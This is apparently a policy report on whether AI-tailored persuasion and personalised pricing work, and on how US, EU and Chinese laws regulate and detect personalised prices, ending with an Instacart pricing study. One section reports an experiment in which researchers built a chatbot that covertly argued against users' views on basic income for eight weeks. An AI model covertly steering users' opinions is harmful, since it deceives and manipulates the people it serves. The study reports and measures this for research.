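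The models had much richer information here than in most earlier work, since people's own explanations of their views are more specific than their age or party. The gain from tailoring was still small, and other changes did far more. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 pp compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive. Choosing replies with a model trained to predict persuasion added 2.32 pp for open-source models. Moral reframing, a common way of fitting an argument to its audience, recasts an issue in terms of the listener's own moral values. Models that used it were less persuasive than models with the basic instruction.

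These experiments tested models only up to early 2025. Much stronger models exist now, and tailoring may work better with them. They could use personal information more skilfully, but they could also write better generic arguments, so the advantage of tailoring depends on which ability improves faster.

### Weak comparisons

Most results that favour tailoring compare it with something weaker than the best single message for everybody. Before language models, the best-known evidence came from three field experiments that psychologists reported in 2017. The experiments reached more than 3.5 million people, and advertisements that matched a person's extraversion or openness to experience got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones. Purchases after an online advertisement are rare, so a 50% rise might mean three buyers per 10,000 viewers instead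 of two.

Eckles and colleagues objected that the experiments did not randomly assign users to advertisements. An advertising platform shows each advertisement to the users it expects to respond, so a matched advertisement may have reached people who were already more likely to buy than those who saw a mismatched one. The experiments can't fully separate the effect of matching from the effect of the platform's selection of users.

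Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, avoided this problem by randomising inside a survey during the 2020 presidential election. Each participant saw one of five advertisements attacking Joe Biden. Among voters without a party, advertisements that a model picked for each person did 8.7 percentage points better than randomly picked ones. Among partisans, the difference was negligible. But a campaign with five advertisements would test them and use the best, not pick one at random. Some of the 8.7 points probably comes from avoiding the weakest advertisements, which a campaign could do without knowing anything about individual voters.

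A mismatched message is an even weaker comparison. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon and colleagues (2024) report four studies in which people found political advertisements more persuasive when the advertisements suited their personality. They estimate that, for every 100,000 people, moving from a typical mismatch to a perfect match would persuade 2,490 more, and moving from the worst match to the best would persuade 11,405 more. They count people as persuaded if they rate the advertisement above the middle of a five-point persuasiveness scale. People can rate an advertisement as persuasive without changing their minds, or the reverse, so the figures do not show how many votes would change.

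Some results in favour of personalised AI compare it with a human. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, summarise the best-known finding of Salvi and colleagues as GPT-4, with demographic information about its opponent, outpersuading a human in about two-thirds of debates. This result combines the effect of the information with the difference between GPT-4 and a human. The relevant comparison for a ban is between GPT-4 with the information and GPT-4 without it.

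Experiments by Meguellati and colleagues suggest that AI's advantage over human experts lies in general persuasion techniques rather than in tailoring to personality. When AI and human experts both wrote advertisements for a particular personality trait, people chose the AI's 51.1% of the time, effectively a tie. When both used general techniques, such as appeals to authority or to what other people do, people chose the AI's 59.1% of the time.

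### Declared traits, guessed traits and misdirected appeals

In the experiments with GPT-4 and in the British conversations, people told the researchers about themselves. A campaign often has only inferred traits, which can be badly wrong for a given person. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, messages tailored to the wrong traits were half as effective as untailored ones. On those figures, a campaign that sometimes guessed wrong would do worse than the accurate tailoring in the table, which was already less effective than the untailored messages.

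Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, studied the same risk with real money. Each participant read six short social media posts asking for donations to six cancer charities, and could donate any part of a ten-cent bonus. Some posts were generic. Others were tailored to one of 24 groups of Americans, defined by age (three groups), gender, political side and whether they were religious. Participants also saw posts tailored to the opposite group, so a religious older man on the right might read an appeal meant for a nonreligious young woman on the left.

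In the first experiment, with 658 participants, personalised posts raised no more in donations than generic ones, and misdirected posts raised measurably less. In the second, with 642 participants, personalised posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for misdirected ones. Personalised posts therefore raised about a quarter of a cent more per post than generic ones. In both experiments, people rated the AI's misdirected posts as less persuasive than its generic ones.

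A mismatch on every trait is an extreme error, and a model that got only someone's age wrong would probably do less damage. The gain in the second experiment also comes from group targeting, and a ban on individual targeting would not cover it. Each of the 24 kinds of person includes millions of Americans, all of whom could get the same post.

### Targeting people who know about it

Metson's *The behavioural effects of individual-level message tailoring* reports a test by a British pressure group in a real campaign. The group randomly divided a mailing list of 9,293 people. Some got no email, and the others got an ordinary email asking them to sign a petition, a version tailored with information about them as individuals, or a tailored version that said it was tailored. All three emails produced signatures. The tailored email did no better than the ordinary one, but the one that announced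 its tailoring did substantially better than both.

Metson thinks the announcement made the group look responsive to its supporters. If so, the benefit came from people knowing that someone had noticed them. Covert tailoring, the kind that worries critics of manipulation, brought no significant benefit. But the people on the list already supported the group, and strangers might react differently to learning that a campaign holds data about them.

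Telling people that they are being targeted does not reliably protect them. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025), Carrella, Simchon and colleagues showed people pop-up warnings alongside political advertisements that matched their personality. In three studies, the matched advertisements kept a persuasive advantage.

Fine targeting might be better at putting people off than at winning them over. In *Nano-targeting or mass appeal, what makes persuasive climate communications?*, Sorace, Robinson and colleagues (2025) first asked a representative British sample to choose between pairs of climate messages, each randomly assembled from parts such as a hopeful introduction, a tax incentive or a ban. They combined the most popular parts into one message for everyone, and trained a model to predict which parts each individual would like.

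In a new sample, the message for everyone raised support for net zero policies from 42% to 52%, and comfortably beat the messages the model assembled for individuals. The individual messages did better only among people who already favoured climate action. However, messages the model predicted a person would dislike lowered support more than messages it predicted the person would like raised it. A campaign against a policy could therefore show each voter the parts she would find most objectionable. It could also show everyone the least popular part, and Sorace and colleagues' summary gives no figures for how much more individual targeting would achieve.

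### Conversations against fixed messages

AI models seem to persuade people more by talking with them than by sending them a message. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, some participants talked with a model and others read a persuasive 200-word text it had written. Talking with GPT-4o was 2.94 percentage points (41%) more persuasive than reading its text, and talking with GPT-4.5 was 3.60 points (52%) more persuasive. These gains were about seven or eight times the gain from personal data. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

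*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. Support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state tuition at public colleges rose by about 20 percentage points after a conversation with a chatbot and by 13.5 points after the video. Their earlier work with an older model had found no significant difference between the chatbot and the advertisement.

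By contrast, the interactive exchanges that Argyle and colleagues tested were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The British experiments deserve more weight because they were much larger, and so more likely to detect a difference of 3 percentage points, and because they covered more issues and used some stronger models.

Conversations can respond to people, but they may also persuade better than fixed messages simply by giving more reasons. The British conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the chatbots in Chen and colleagues' first experiment wrote a median of 614 words, several times what a speaker can say in a one-minute video. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in 91,000 conversations and found that the strategies that made models use more claims also made them more persuasive, by about 0.30 percentage points per claim. At that rate, 12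 extra claims would account for the whole gain from talking to GPT-4.5. This estimate is rough because it comes from comparing only a handful of strategies.

Lin and colleagues (2025), who tested 12 models in experiments about three elections, also found that instructions to use information made models more persuasive. But Chen and colleagues found that such instructions made Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT less persuasive. In the British experiments, the methods that increased persuasion also made the models less accurate.

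### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

In all of these chatbot studies, the researchers paid participants to discuss politics. Velez and colleagues instead tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks to become familiar with it. In August 2026, they randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to different versions for another eight weeks.

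One version of the chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one open conversation. Velez and colleagues also treated a question about a $1,500 monthly payment as a referendum. The open conversation changed the result by 21 percentage points, while covert persuasion changed it by about 1 point, which is not distinguishable from zero.

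The covert chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never saw a mention, even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested questions to the platform. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings got more than twice as many mentions as those with few openings, but were no more persuaded. Users of the covert version were slightly more likely to think that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

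The experiment did not test the effect of personalisation. The covert chatbot chose its side according to each user's opinion and could draw on preferences users had brought over from other chatbots, but no comparison group received the same persuasion without these features. The results show that a chatbot cannot persuade without a conversation, which also limits what a personalised one could achieve. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, only about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting.

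Effects this small could still matter in a close election. A company could also argue more forcefully than this chatbot did, but that would make the persuasion easier to notice.

### Is a conversation individual targeting?

The experiments treat personalisation and conversation as separate, but whether they are is a matter of interpretation. If a tenant tells a chatbot that she is worried about her rent and it replies with an argument about rents, it has used data about her to choose that argument. On this reading, every persuasive conversation targets an individual, even if the chatbot knew nothing about that person when it began.

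The 0.43 percentage points would then measure only the benefit of knowing about a person in advance, beyond what the model learns while talking to her. That benefit may be small partly because people reveal the most useful facts themselves within a few replies. The much larger gain from conversation would include the value of tailoring to what they reveal.

If the British results held in a real campaign, a ban on using stored personal data would reduce a persuasive chatbot's effect by about 5%. Also banning chatbots from adapting to what people say would leave the campaign with fixed messages, which were about 30% less persuasive than conversations.

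This reading is open to doubt, because a conversation also holds people's attention for longer and gives them more information, and neither depends on adapting to the individual. People also choose some of the arguments they see. A reader who looks up her own questions on a campaign's website gets different arguments from her neighbour, much as cinema customers choose their own size of popcorn, and hardly anyone would call that individual targeting. A chatbot that only answers questions is similar, but one that asks a woman about her worries and then builds its case around them seems closer to a canvasser who adapts to each voter.

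An experiment could estimate how much the adaptation matters. Researchers could let some people talk to a chatbot and show others a transcript of the same chatbot's conversation with someone else. Both groups would get the same number of words and the same facts, but only the first group would get replies to what they had said. Because reading a transcript may hold people's attention less well than taking part, a third group could talk to a chatbot that asked questions and ignored the answers. If the first group were persuaded no more than the third, little of the advantage of conversation would come from targeting.

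## How pricing laws draw the line

American lawmakers have begun to ban personalised pricing without waiting for firmer evidence of its effects. FPF's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026), an overview by the Future of Privacy Forum, counts more than 100 state and federal bills on the subject in 2026 alone. These are the ones that have got furthest:

| Place | What the ban covers | Status in early December 2026 |
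|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Untaxed food, in shops of at least 15,000 square feet and through delivery services | In force since 1 October 2026 |
| Connecticut | Goods from any retailer, and food delivery services | Takes effect on 1 February 2027 |
| New Jersey | Groceries and household goods such as cleaning products and pet food | Takes effect on 1 August 2027 |
| Seattle | Groceries | Signed in October 2026 |
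| New York City | Goods and services of all kinds | Awaiting the mayor |
| New York State | Goods and services, with exceptions for insurance and credit | Awaiting the governor |
| California | Retailers | Passed the Assembly but did not become law |
| Colorado | All retailers | Passed both chambers but did not become law |

The New York City Council passed its bill by 44 votes to 5 on 12 November. On 4 December, intro.nyc's tracking page, *NYC Council Introduction 891* (2026), still listed it as awaiting the mayor's decision. Smalley reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani celebrated the vote. A city bill becomes law without a signature if the mayor does nothing for 30 days, so this one will probably do so by mid-December.

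The state's bill, the One Fair Price Act, is less certain. Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December to act on it, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Business lobbyists were still urging her on 1 December to veto it (Bolt, 2026, *NYS Surveillance Pricing bill could limit discounts; Business Council urges veto*). She can also insist on changes as a condition of signing. Consumer Reports' *New York City expected to become the second city in the nation* warns that a state law that overrides local rules could weaken or cancel the city's ban.

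In May, MultiState's *State Surveillance Pricing Laws Spread as Maryland Leads the Way* (2026) described Colorado's bill as waiting for the governor's signature, and California's was still before the legislature in August. Neither state was on Consumer Reports' 12 November list of places with bans, so neither bill had become law by then.

### One shopper or a group of shoppers

Suppose a supermarket's model picks out 2,500 households that probably have several children, and the supermarket charges all of them 30 cents more for milk. Whether this is legal depends on a few words in each law.

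Maryland bars food retailers from using personal data to set a higher price that is "specific to a consumer" or, in a second clause, a higher price for "a single consumer". None of the other laws comes as close to banning individual targeting alone. The milk surcharge is probably legal there, because 2,500 households pay it.

A lawyer could argue otherwise, since "specific to a consumer" can mean either that nobody else pays the price or that the shop set it using that customer's data. On the first reading, a supermarket can escape the law by rounding its prices until many people share each one. On the second, the milk surcharge is illegal, because the software used each household's data to set its price. The law has been in force for only two months, so courts have had little time to choose between these readings. Maryland does protect groups in one respect, by barring shops from using data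 that reveal a legally protected characteristic to deny customers an advantage that others get. This applies to data about groups as well as individuals.

Connecticut's definition removes the doubt by adding "or group of consumers", which makes the milk surcharge illegal. The definition applies only if the seller collected the data, directly or indirectly, through technology such as a camera, sensor or device tracking. It does not cover a market trader who raises a price after noticing a customer's expensive watch.

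New Jersey's law also covers groups, and it is wider in two other ways. It includes data "derived, or inferred from other data", so it would probably cover a pricing network that never labels anyone as poor, because its estimate of each customer's chance of buying is derived from other data. It also applies when an algorithm only recommends a price, so a supermarket can't avoid the law by having a manager approve each price.

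New York's two bills don't distinguish between targeting one person and targeting a group. Both define surveillance pricing as pricing in which an algorithm uses personal data to offer different customers different prices for the same thing. A shop that splits a million customers into two halves and charges each half a different price is covered if it used personal data to split them. Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026) explains that the state bill defines personal data as anything that someone could reasonably link to a particular consumer or device. A student card would qualify, so the bill has to exempt ordinary student discounts.

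### Group prices return as exceptions

All of these laws permit discounts for students, veterans or similar groups, and most now distinguish group prices from individual ones through the conditions they set for those discounts.

In Connecticut, a retailer may offer a discount to everyone in "a broadly defined group", such as veterans, if the terms are uniform and public. New Jersey also requires a broadly defined group, and the eligibility conditions must be public, conspicuous and the same for everyone who meets them. To show what counts as broad, the New York State bill lists veterans, serving military personnel, seniors, teachers, employees and people who share a date of birth. Members of these groups know they belong, unlike the 2,500 households in the supermarket's model. A supermarket could still argue over whether a small but easily recognised group, such as "parents of twins", is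 broadly defined.

New York State adds a test of how the shop learned the shopper's status. According to the bill's text, as published by the New York State Senate, the shopper must declare the status "affirmatively and knowingly", and the shop may not have "derived or inferred" it from other data. A teacher who ticks a box can get the teachers' discount, but a shop that notices she buys a lot of red pens and exercise books can't give it to her on that basis. The rule excludes correct inferences as well as wrong ones, so a teacher who never sees the box pays full price.

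Exceptions for loyalty schemes allow prices that depend on one person's record. The New York State bill lets a scheme offer discount tiers based on a member's past purchases, if the shop discloses the tiers clearly and doesn't combine the purchase history with other personal data. A shop could therefore run the dollar-off-per-purchase scheme described earlier. New Jersey requires enrolment to be voluntary and terms to be uniform, and forbids shops from using data gathered under its exceptions for other purposes without consent.

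Here is how four prices for the same carton of milk would fare:

| Price | Maryland | Connecticut | New Jersey | New York State bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cents more for one shopper, from her app data | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 30 cents more for 2,500 households that a model has grouped | Probably allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 30 cents less for one shopper, from her app data, with no published rule | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
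| 30 cents less for anyone with a student card, advertised in the shop | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Outside Maryland, then, lawmakers have in effect adopted the published-criterion test, so a price is legally safe mainly when the rule behind it is public. New York State has added a version of the declared-trait test. These choices fit the argument about prices that shoppers can't compare better than the idea that targeting one person is wrong in itself.

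Critics on both sides say the exceptions are in the wrong place. Consumer Reports thinks New York City's are too generous. Its policy staff object that the city bill lets shops use purchase history to offer shoppers different discounts. A retailer could withhold a discount on nappies from a customer who often buys baby products online in the middle of the night with rush delivery, because it has concluded that she is too desperate to shop around. They also object that the bill allows location data as a measure of local supply and demand. People in a neighbourhood with few grocers and poor public transport could then pay more for delivery because they have no alternative. This would exploit need through a group price, which neither a ban on individual targeting nor this bill would prevent. In a June memo on the state bill, Consumer Reports (2026) asked for similar changes and a requirement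 that shops publish their discounted prices.

Businesses think the exceptions are too narrow. The Business Council of New York State (2026) gives the example of a shopper who looks at a winter coat, leaves it in her online basket, and gets an email a week later offering another 10% off. An algorithm has used her browsing history to lower the price for her alone, which is surveillance pricing under the state's definition. The council's leaflet quotes an earlier version of the bill, but the email would probably be illegal under the version that passed too. That version still requires discounts to be available on equal terms to everyone who meets a disclosed rule.

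Connecticut treats the coat example differently. It permits discounts meant to keep a customer or win back a lapsed one, as long as the retailer prominently posts the discount and its terms. The shop could announce 10% off anything left in a basket for a week, but many customers would then leave their coats there to get the discount. That wouldn't be bad for buyers, since Kuang and colleagues' model suggests that people who can choose their own price group do at least as well as under a uniform price, but the shop would probably stop making the offer.

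The Partnership for New York City (2026), a business group, adds that the city's and the state's bills differ on which discounts they permit. It expects that shops facing two sets of rules, and two possible penalties for the same price, would stop offering discounts based on data. The group is lobbying against the city bill, but its point about two definitions is reasonable, and EPIC had made the same argument when it asked Maryland to reuse an existing definition of personal data.

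### Surcharges that become discounts

Maryland bars only higher prices. The trouble is that "higher" needs something to compare with, and the seller chooses the list price.

Suppose a shop has 100 customers who each buy one item. It lists the item at $10 and uses personal data to add a $2 surcharge for 40 of them, so it takes in 60 × $10 + 40 × $12 = $1,080. If the shop instead lists the item at $12 and uses the same data to give the other 60 customers $2 off, every customer pays the same price as before and the shop still takes in $1,080. A ban on using personal data to raise prices forbids the first arrangement and permits the second.

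*NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (Kim, 2026) describes an investigation of Target's app, where a 55-inch television was priced at $499 or $599 depending on whether the shopper was inside the store. Target could describe the same $100 difference as a surcharge for some people or a discount for others.

Lawmakers could try several fixes for the comparison price. One is to require that enough people really pay it. Under the Massachusetts rule on fake discounts that Hepner described, a seller is safe if it made at least 40% of its recent sales at the higher price. In the example, 40 of the 100 customers pay $12, so the shop would pass. If only 39 paid $12, the shop could pass by surcharging one more.

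In principle, a better comparison is the price the shop would charge without personal data. In the made-up shop from the start of the report, that price was $50. With personal data, the shop charged bargain hunters $40 and regulars $60, a $10 surcharge for the regulars. But the shop would list the item at $60 and advertise $20 off for bargain hunters, so a regulator could show the surcharge only by working out the $50 price, which appears on no receipt. The choice of comparison also affects who seems to gain, as it did at ZipRecruiter.

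Connecticut and New Jersey avoid this problem in their main prohibitions, which cover lower prices as well as higher ones. The problem remains in Connecticut's exceptions, which protect a "discounted price", and in New York State's, under which, according to Loeb & Loeb, a shop may not use personal data to change the reference price. A shop can satisfy that rule by setting a high reference price for everyone without using personal data, then running a generous loyalty scheme. Most customers would join, and people who don't want to be tracked or haven't noticed the scheme would pay the high price.

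Relabelling has disadvantages for the seller. A shop that lists an item at $12 looks more expensive on a price-comparison site than a rival that lists it at $10, and it can never charge anyone more than $12. A secret surcharge has neither disadvantage. A public ceiling can help buyers a lot, as the simulated cap on ZipRecruiter's fees showed. But Maryland's law doesn't limit how high the ceiling may be, so only competition would keep it down.

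Banning surcharges while allowing equivalent discounts also carries a legal risk. New York once banned surcharges for paying by credit card but let shops offer discounts for cash. In *Expressions Hair Design v. Schneiderman* (2017), merchants argued that this law controlled only how they described their prices. The US Supreme Court agreed that the law regulated speech and sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether it was constitutional. A Maryland supermarket could try the same argument, but it would be weaker there because Maryland's law also depends on whether the shop used personal data, which is conduct rather than speech.

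### Labels instead of bans

Since 10 November 2025, New York State has required businesses that use an algorithm and personal data to set a price to display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349-A* defines dynamic pricing as pricing that "fluctuates dependent on conditions", and personalised algorithmic pricing as dynamic pricing that uses personal data. The law also covers some group prices. According to *New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Law Takes Effect* (2025), the state's attorney general, Letitia James, issued an alert telling consumers that businesses must now disclose practices such as charging higher prices based on postcode.

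The label is the same whether the data raised the price or lowered it. Connecticut's label is more informative, since sellers outside the state's ban, such as hotels, will have to display "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" when they advertise a price raised in this way online. The baseline problem applies here too, because a seller that presents the price as a discount from a higher one doesn't need the label. A seller charging the "bona fide market price" doesn't need it either, but that price is hard to establish for a hotel room whose price changes every day.

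The National Retail Federation sued to block New York's law before it took effect, arguing that the label forced shops to display a misleading and alarming message, in breach of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A federal court in Manhattan dismissed the suit in October 2025. Courts are more tolerant of rules that make businesses disclose plain facts than of rules that stop them from speaking. Since the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer*, they have asked whether the required statement is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and reasonably related to a legitimate purpose. The judge, Jed Rakoff, found that the label met this test. The label is accurate, even if some shoppers will take it as a warning.

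If Hochul signs the One Fair Price Act, the label will disappear because the practice it describes will be illegal. Businesses whose algorithms change prices more than once a day using only market conditions will instead have to disclose that they do so, how often, and which conditions affect the price. New York would then ban personalised pricing and regulate dynamic pricing through disclosure, which would at least distinguish the two.

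### The FTC's draft policy

Congress hasn't given the FTC the power to ban personalised pricing, and the agency acknowledges this in its draft policy of 19 August 2026. The draft relies instead on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive and unfair business practices.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to her decision. If shoppers wrongly assume that everyone sees the same price and the shop doesn't correct them, the FTC considers the omission likely to be deceptive, since a shopper who knew that prices varied could use a private browsing window or go elsewhere.

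A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. In one of the draft's hypothetical cases, a retailer reads court filings, finds that a customer was recently the victim of a crime, and charges her more for home-security cameras. The higher price is the injury, and she can't avoid it because she doesn't know about it. Any benefits of personalised pricing would remain if the retailer told her. In another hypothetical case, a ride-hailing company charges more to people who have no rival apps on their phones.

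The draft asks for more than New York's label provides. A seller should disclose that the price is personal, what it is based on and what types of data were used. Telling a customer that she has a "specially selected" price would probably be misleading. It would probably be enough to say that the price reflects an estimate of what she is willing to pay, based on her earlier purchases through the same account. The FTC compares this to the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires a lender that charges someone more because of a credit report to tell the borrower why, so that the borrower can correct mistakes. A shop that fully complied with New York's law could therefore still violate the federal policy.

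In a footnote, the FTC's draft leaves open whether a personalised price can be unfair when the seller has disclosed everything. The answer depends on the second part of the unfairness test, which is whether the customer could reasonably avoid the injury. A customer who learns why the cameras cost more can usually buy them from another shop, but a ride-hailing passenger in a medical emergency may have no other choice. If the FTC decided that such injuries are unavoidable even with disclosure, the result would be a rule against exploiting need, close to the purpose-based proposal discussed earlier. For now, the draft would let the ride-hailing company charge that passenger more if it explained why.

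The duty to disclose also depends on what consumers expect. The draft treats insurance and credit as markets where people know that prices are personal, and ordinary retail as one where they don't. It gives no test for cases in between, such as hotels or event tickets. If personalised pricing became common in supermarkets, shoppers might stop expecting one price for all, and the duty would weaken as the practice spread.

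The draft also sets no threshold for how many people must share a price. It addresses prices that vary with consumers' personal data, so it would cover the milk surcharge for 2,500 households, while a student discount would rarely deceive anyone. Even once final, the policy would not bind the public, and the FTC would have to prove in each case that a seller had broken an existing law.

### Rules in the European Union and China

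Since May 2022, the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, as amended in 2019, has required traders who sell online or by phone to tell consumers, before they are bound by the contract, if the price "was personalised on the basis of automated decision-making". An explanatory note to the amendment mentions prices for specific consumers and for specific categories of consumer, so the rule covers group prices that depend on profiling. The note excludes prices that change with market demand without personalisation. Traders don't have to reveal which data they used or whether the price went up, so the European notice is about as informative as New York's and much less informative than the one the FTC proposes. The GDPR also applies, and Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius think it requires consent.

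China restricts the prices themselves. Article 24 of its Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, bars businesses that use automated decision-making from giving individuals "unreasonable" differential treatment in prices and other terms of trade. Rules on recommendation algorithms repeated the ban in 2022 and specified that companies may not exploit information such as consumers' preferences and buying habits in this way. Regulations in force since July 2024 add that a business may not charge different prices for the same product on the same terms without consumers' knowledge.

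The legality of a price difference then depends on what counts as "unreasonable". China's 2021 antitrust guidelines for online platforms, which apply to dominant companies, give some idea of what officials would accept. They allow introductory offers for new users within a reasonable period, and random differences that follow fair and non-discriminatory rules. The second exception would seem to cover a price test like Amazon's. Chinese law has no exception based on group size, so a platform that charged all its loyal users more than its new ones, a common complaint in China, would have to justify the difference however many loyal users it had.

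## How personalised pricing is detected and punished

A shopper who pays $4.79 for eggs while her neighbour pays $3.99 for the same box usually can't tell why. The shop may have changed its price between the two purchases, run a random test, or used data about her. The new bans and labelling rules apply only if it used her data, so enforcers have to rule out the other two explanations.

### Four kinds of evidence

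Outsiders can compare the prices that many shoppers see at once, compare matched accounts that differ in one trait, or ask a seller for the data it holds on them. Investigators with legal powers can also inspect the seller's software. The table shows what each method would probably find:

| Method | If the price is dynamic | If the seller is running a random test | If the price is personalised |
|---|---|---|---|
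| Many shoppers check one item at the same moment | One price for all | Several prices, unrelated to shoppers' traits | Several prices that follow some trait |
| Matched accounts, checked repeatedly | No difference | Differences that favour neither set of accounts | One set pays more, if the seller uses that trait |
| A customer requests her own data | Ordinary account records | Perhaps the name of a test group | Perhaps a score for price sensitivity |
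| An investigator inspects the software | The price depends on time, stock or demand | The price depends on a random number | The price depends on facts about the customer |

When shoppers all check a price at the same moment, researchers can rule out dynamic pricing as the reason for any differences. Whether they can then distinguish personalised pricing from a random price test depends on what they know about the shoppers. If they asked about age and income but the shop sets prices by browsing history, the prices will look random to them. This method would miss the discreet pricing that Shiller describes, because everyone who checks at the same moment sees the same price.

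Matched accounts give stronger evidence about a single trait. Suppose researchers open 20 accounts that are identical except that ten have an address in a rich neighbourhood. If the shop tossed a coin for each account to choose between a high and a low price, the chance that all ten rich addresses got the high price and the other ten got the low one would be less than one in a million. With only two accounts, the chance would be one in four. The journalist who found cheaper rates for a Manhattan hotel room by appearing to be in Phoenix would have had to repeat his searches many times to rule out random price testing.

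Tests that use new accounts may miss personalised pricing based on years of purchase history, because new accounts have none. A test that varies only the address could also miss prices based on a phone's battery level. If a shop does charge more at addresses in rich areas, it may charge everyone there the same, which is a group price. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to vary a second trait and then a third, and check whether the price kept changing.

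A customer can also ask a seller for the data it holds on her. The GDPR entitles people to a copy of their personal data and, for some automated decisions, to "meaningful information about the logic involved". California gives residents a similar right to their data, including inferences made about them. A file that contains a price-sensitivity score is good evidence that the seller estimates what she would pay. It doesn't prove that the score changed her price or show what other people paid, so customers would need to pool their files and receipts.

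An investigator with the software can enter the same customer twice, changing one fact, and compare the prices. This is the most direct way to see how the program uses the customer's data. But the seller may have replaced the program since the complaint, or may have bought it from another company and not know what goes into it. Investigators therefore need old documents as much as the code. In its *Letter to Instacart* (2026), the House Oversight Committee asks the grocery-delivery company for its data sources, its internal analyses of how consumer data affect prices, and its justifications for the differences.

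### The Instacart study

Instacart had become the best-known suspect because of a study that used the many-shoppers method. Groundwork Collaborative and Consumer Reports ran it in September 2025 with More Perfect Union, a nonprofit news organisation. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes five tests, each at one Safeway or Target store. Volunteers joined a video call for four of them and met in a conference room in Washington, DC, for the fifth. In each test, everyone put the same 18 to 20 items into an Instacart basket at the same time and sent in screenshots without buying anything. The researchers could use screenshots from 193 of the 437 participants.

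About 74% of the items had more than one price. At one Safeway in Washington, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. For items whose price varied, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest. The largest gap was 23%, as with a box of corn flakes that cost some people $2.99 and others $3.69. The price of a whole basket varied by about 7%.

Because everyone looked at the same time, changes in demand can't explain these gaps. The shopper's location can't explain all of them either, since prices varied just as much among the people in the conference room. That leaves random price testing or personalised pricing.

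Instacart told the researchers that ten retailers were testing prices, that it assigned customers to test groups at random by product category and location, and that it used no personal or demographic data. Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices and had been testing how much to add to them.

The study's own results mostly support Instacart's account. Prices differed only slightly by age, race, gender, income and use of Instacart, and the differences were not statistically significant. Shoppers also fell into a few clusters, and everyone in a cluster saw the same price for every item. At the Target in Saint Paul, nearly everyone was in one of seven clusters, with basket totals from $81.24 to $86.78. A program that set prices from hundreds of facts about each customer would be more likely to produce many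 different totals, unless the seller rounded heavily.

The study found no link between prices and shoppers' traits, which makes broad demographic pricing unlikely but does not rule out narrower targeting. As a rough calculation, suppose that basket totals typically differed from the average by $2.50. With 193 shoppers, the study would probably have detected a $1 surcharge on every man, but probably not a $1 surcharge on one shopper in twenty. The researchers also had no shopping history for participants in the Safeway tests. Instacart had advertised that its pricing software, Eversight, could use age, household income and purchase history in experiments. It also told the researchers that food brands "may use behavioral data" to decide on discounts.

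Groundwork Collaborative estimates that the price variation could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year, which is 7% of what Instacart says such a family spends. A family would lose that much only if it always got the most expensive basket, compared with one that always got the cheapest. If shoppers were often randomly reassigned to different prices, most of the gains and losses would cancel out.

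The study also reports that 92% of shoppers at the Seattle Safeway would have paid more than the cheapest group. But 62% of them saw the top price of $4.89 for a box of crackers, so that may have been the ordinary price and the other prices discounts. The result depends on the comparison price, as it does with Maryland's ban on higher prices.

All the shoppers at a Washington Safeway saw a bottle of ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.29 for some and $5.34, $5.39 or $5.59 for others. This could matter legally even if shoppers were assigned these prices at random, because an invented original price can deceive a customer the shop knows nothing about.

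### What happened to Instacart

Consumer Reports published the findings on 9 December 2025. On 22 December, Instacart ended all its item price tests and promised that two families shopping at the same store at the same time would see the same prices. Shops may still charge different prices at different branches, and retailers and brands may still offer promotions. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* adds that partners can keep testing discounts on customers, so the personalisation Instacart had acknowledged was possible can continue.

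Four days before the announcement, Instacart had agreed to pay $60 million in refunds to settle an FTC case. The case was unrelated to the price tests, although people often connect the two. The FTC alleged that Instacart had advertised "free delivery" while charging a mandatory service fee, hidden the refund option, and enrolled people in paid memberships without their informed consent.

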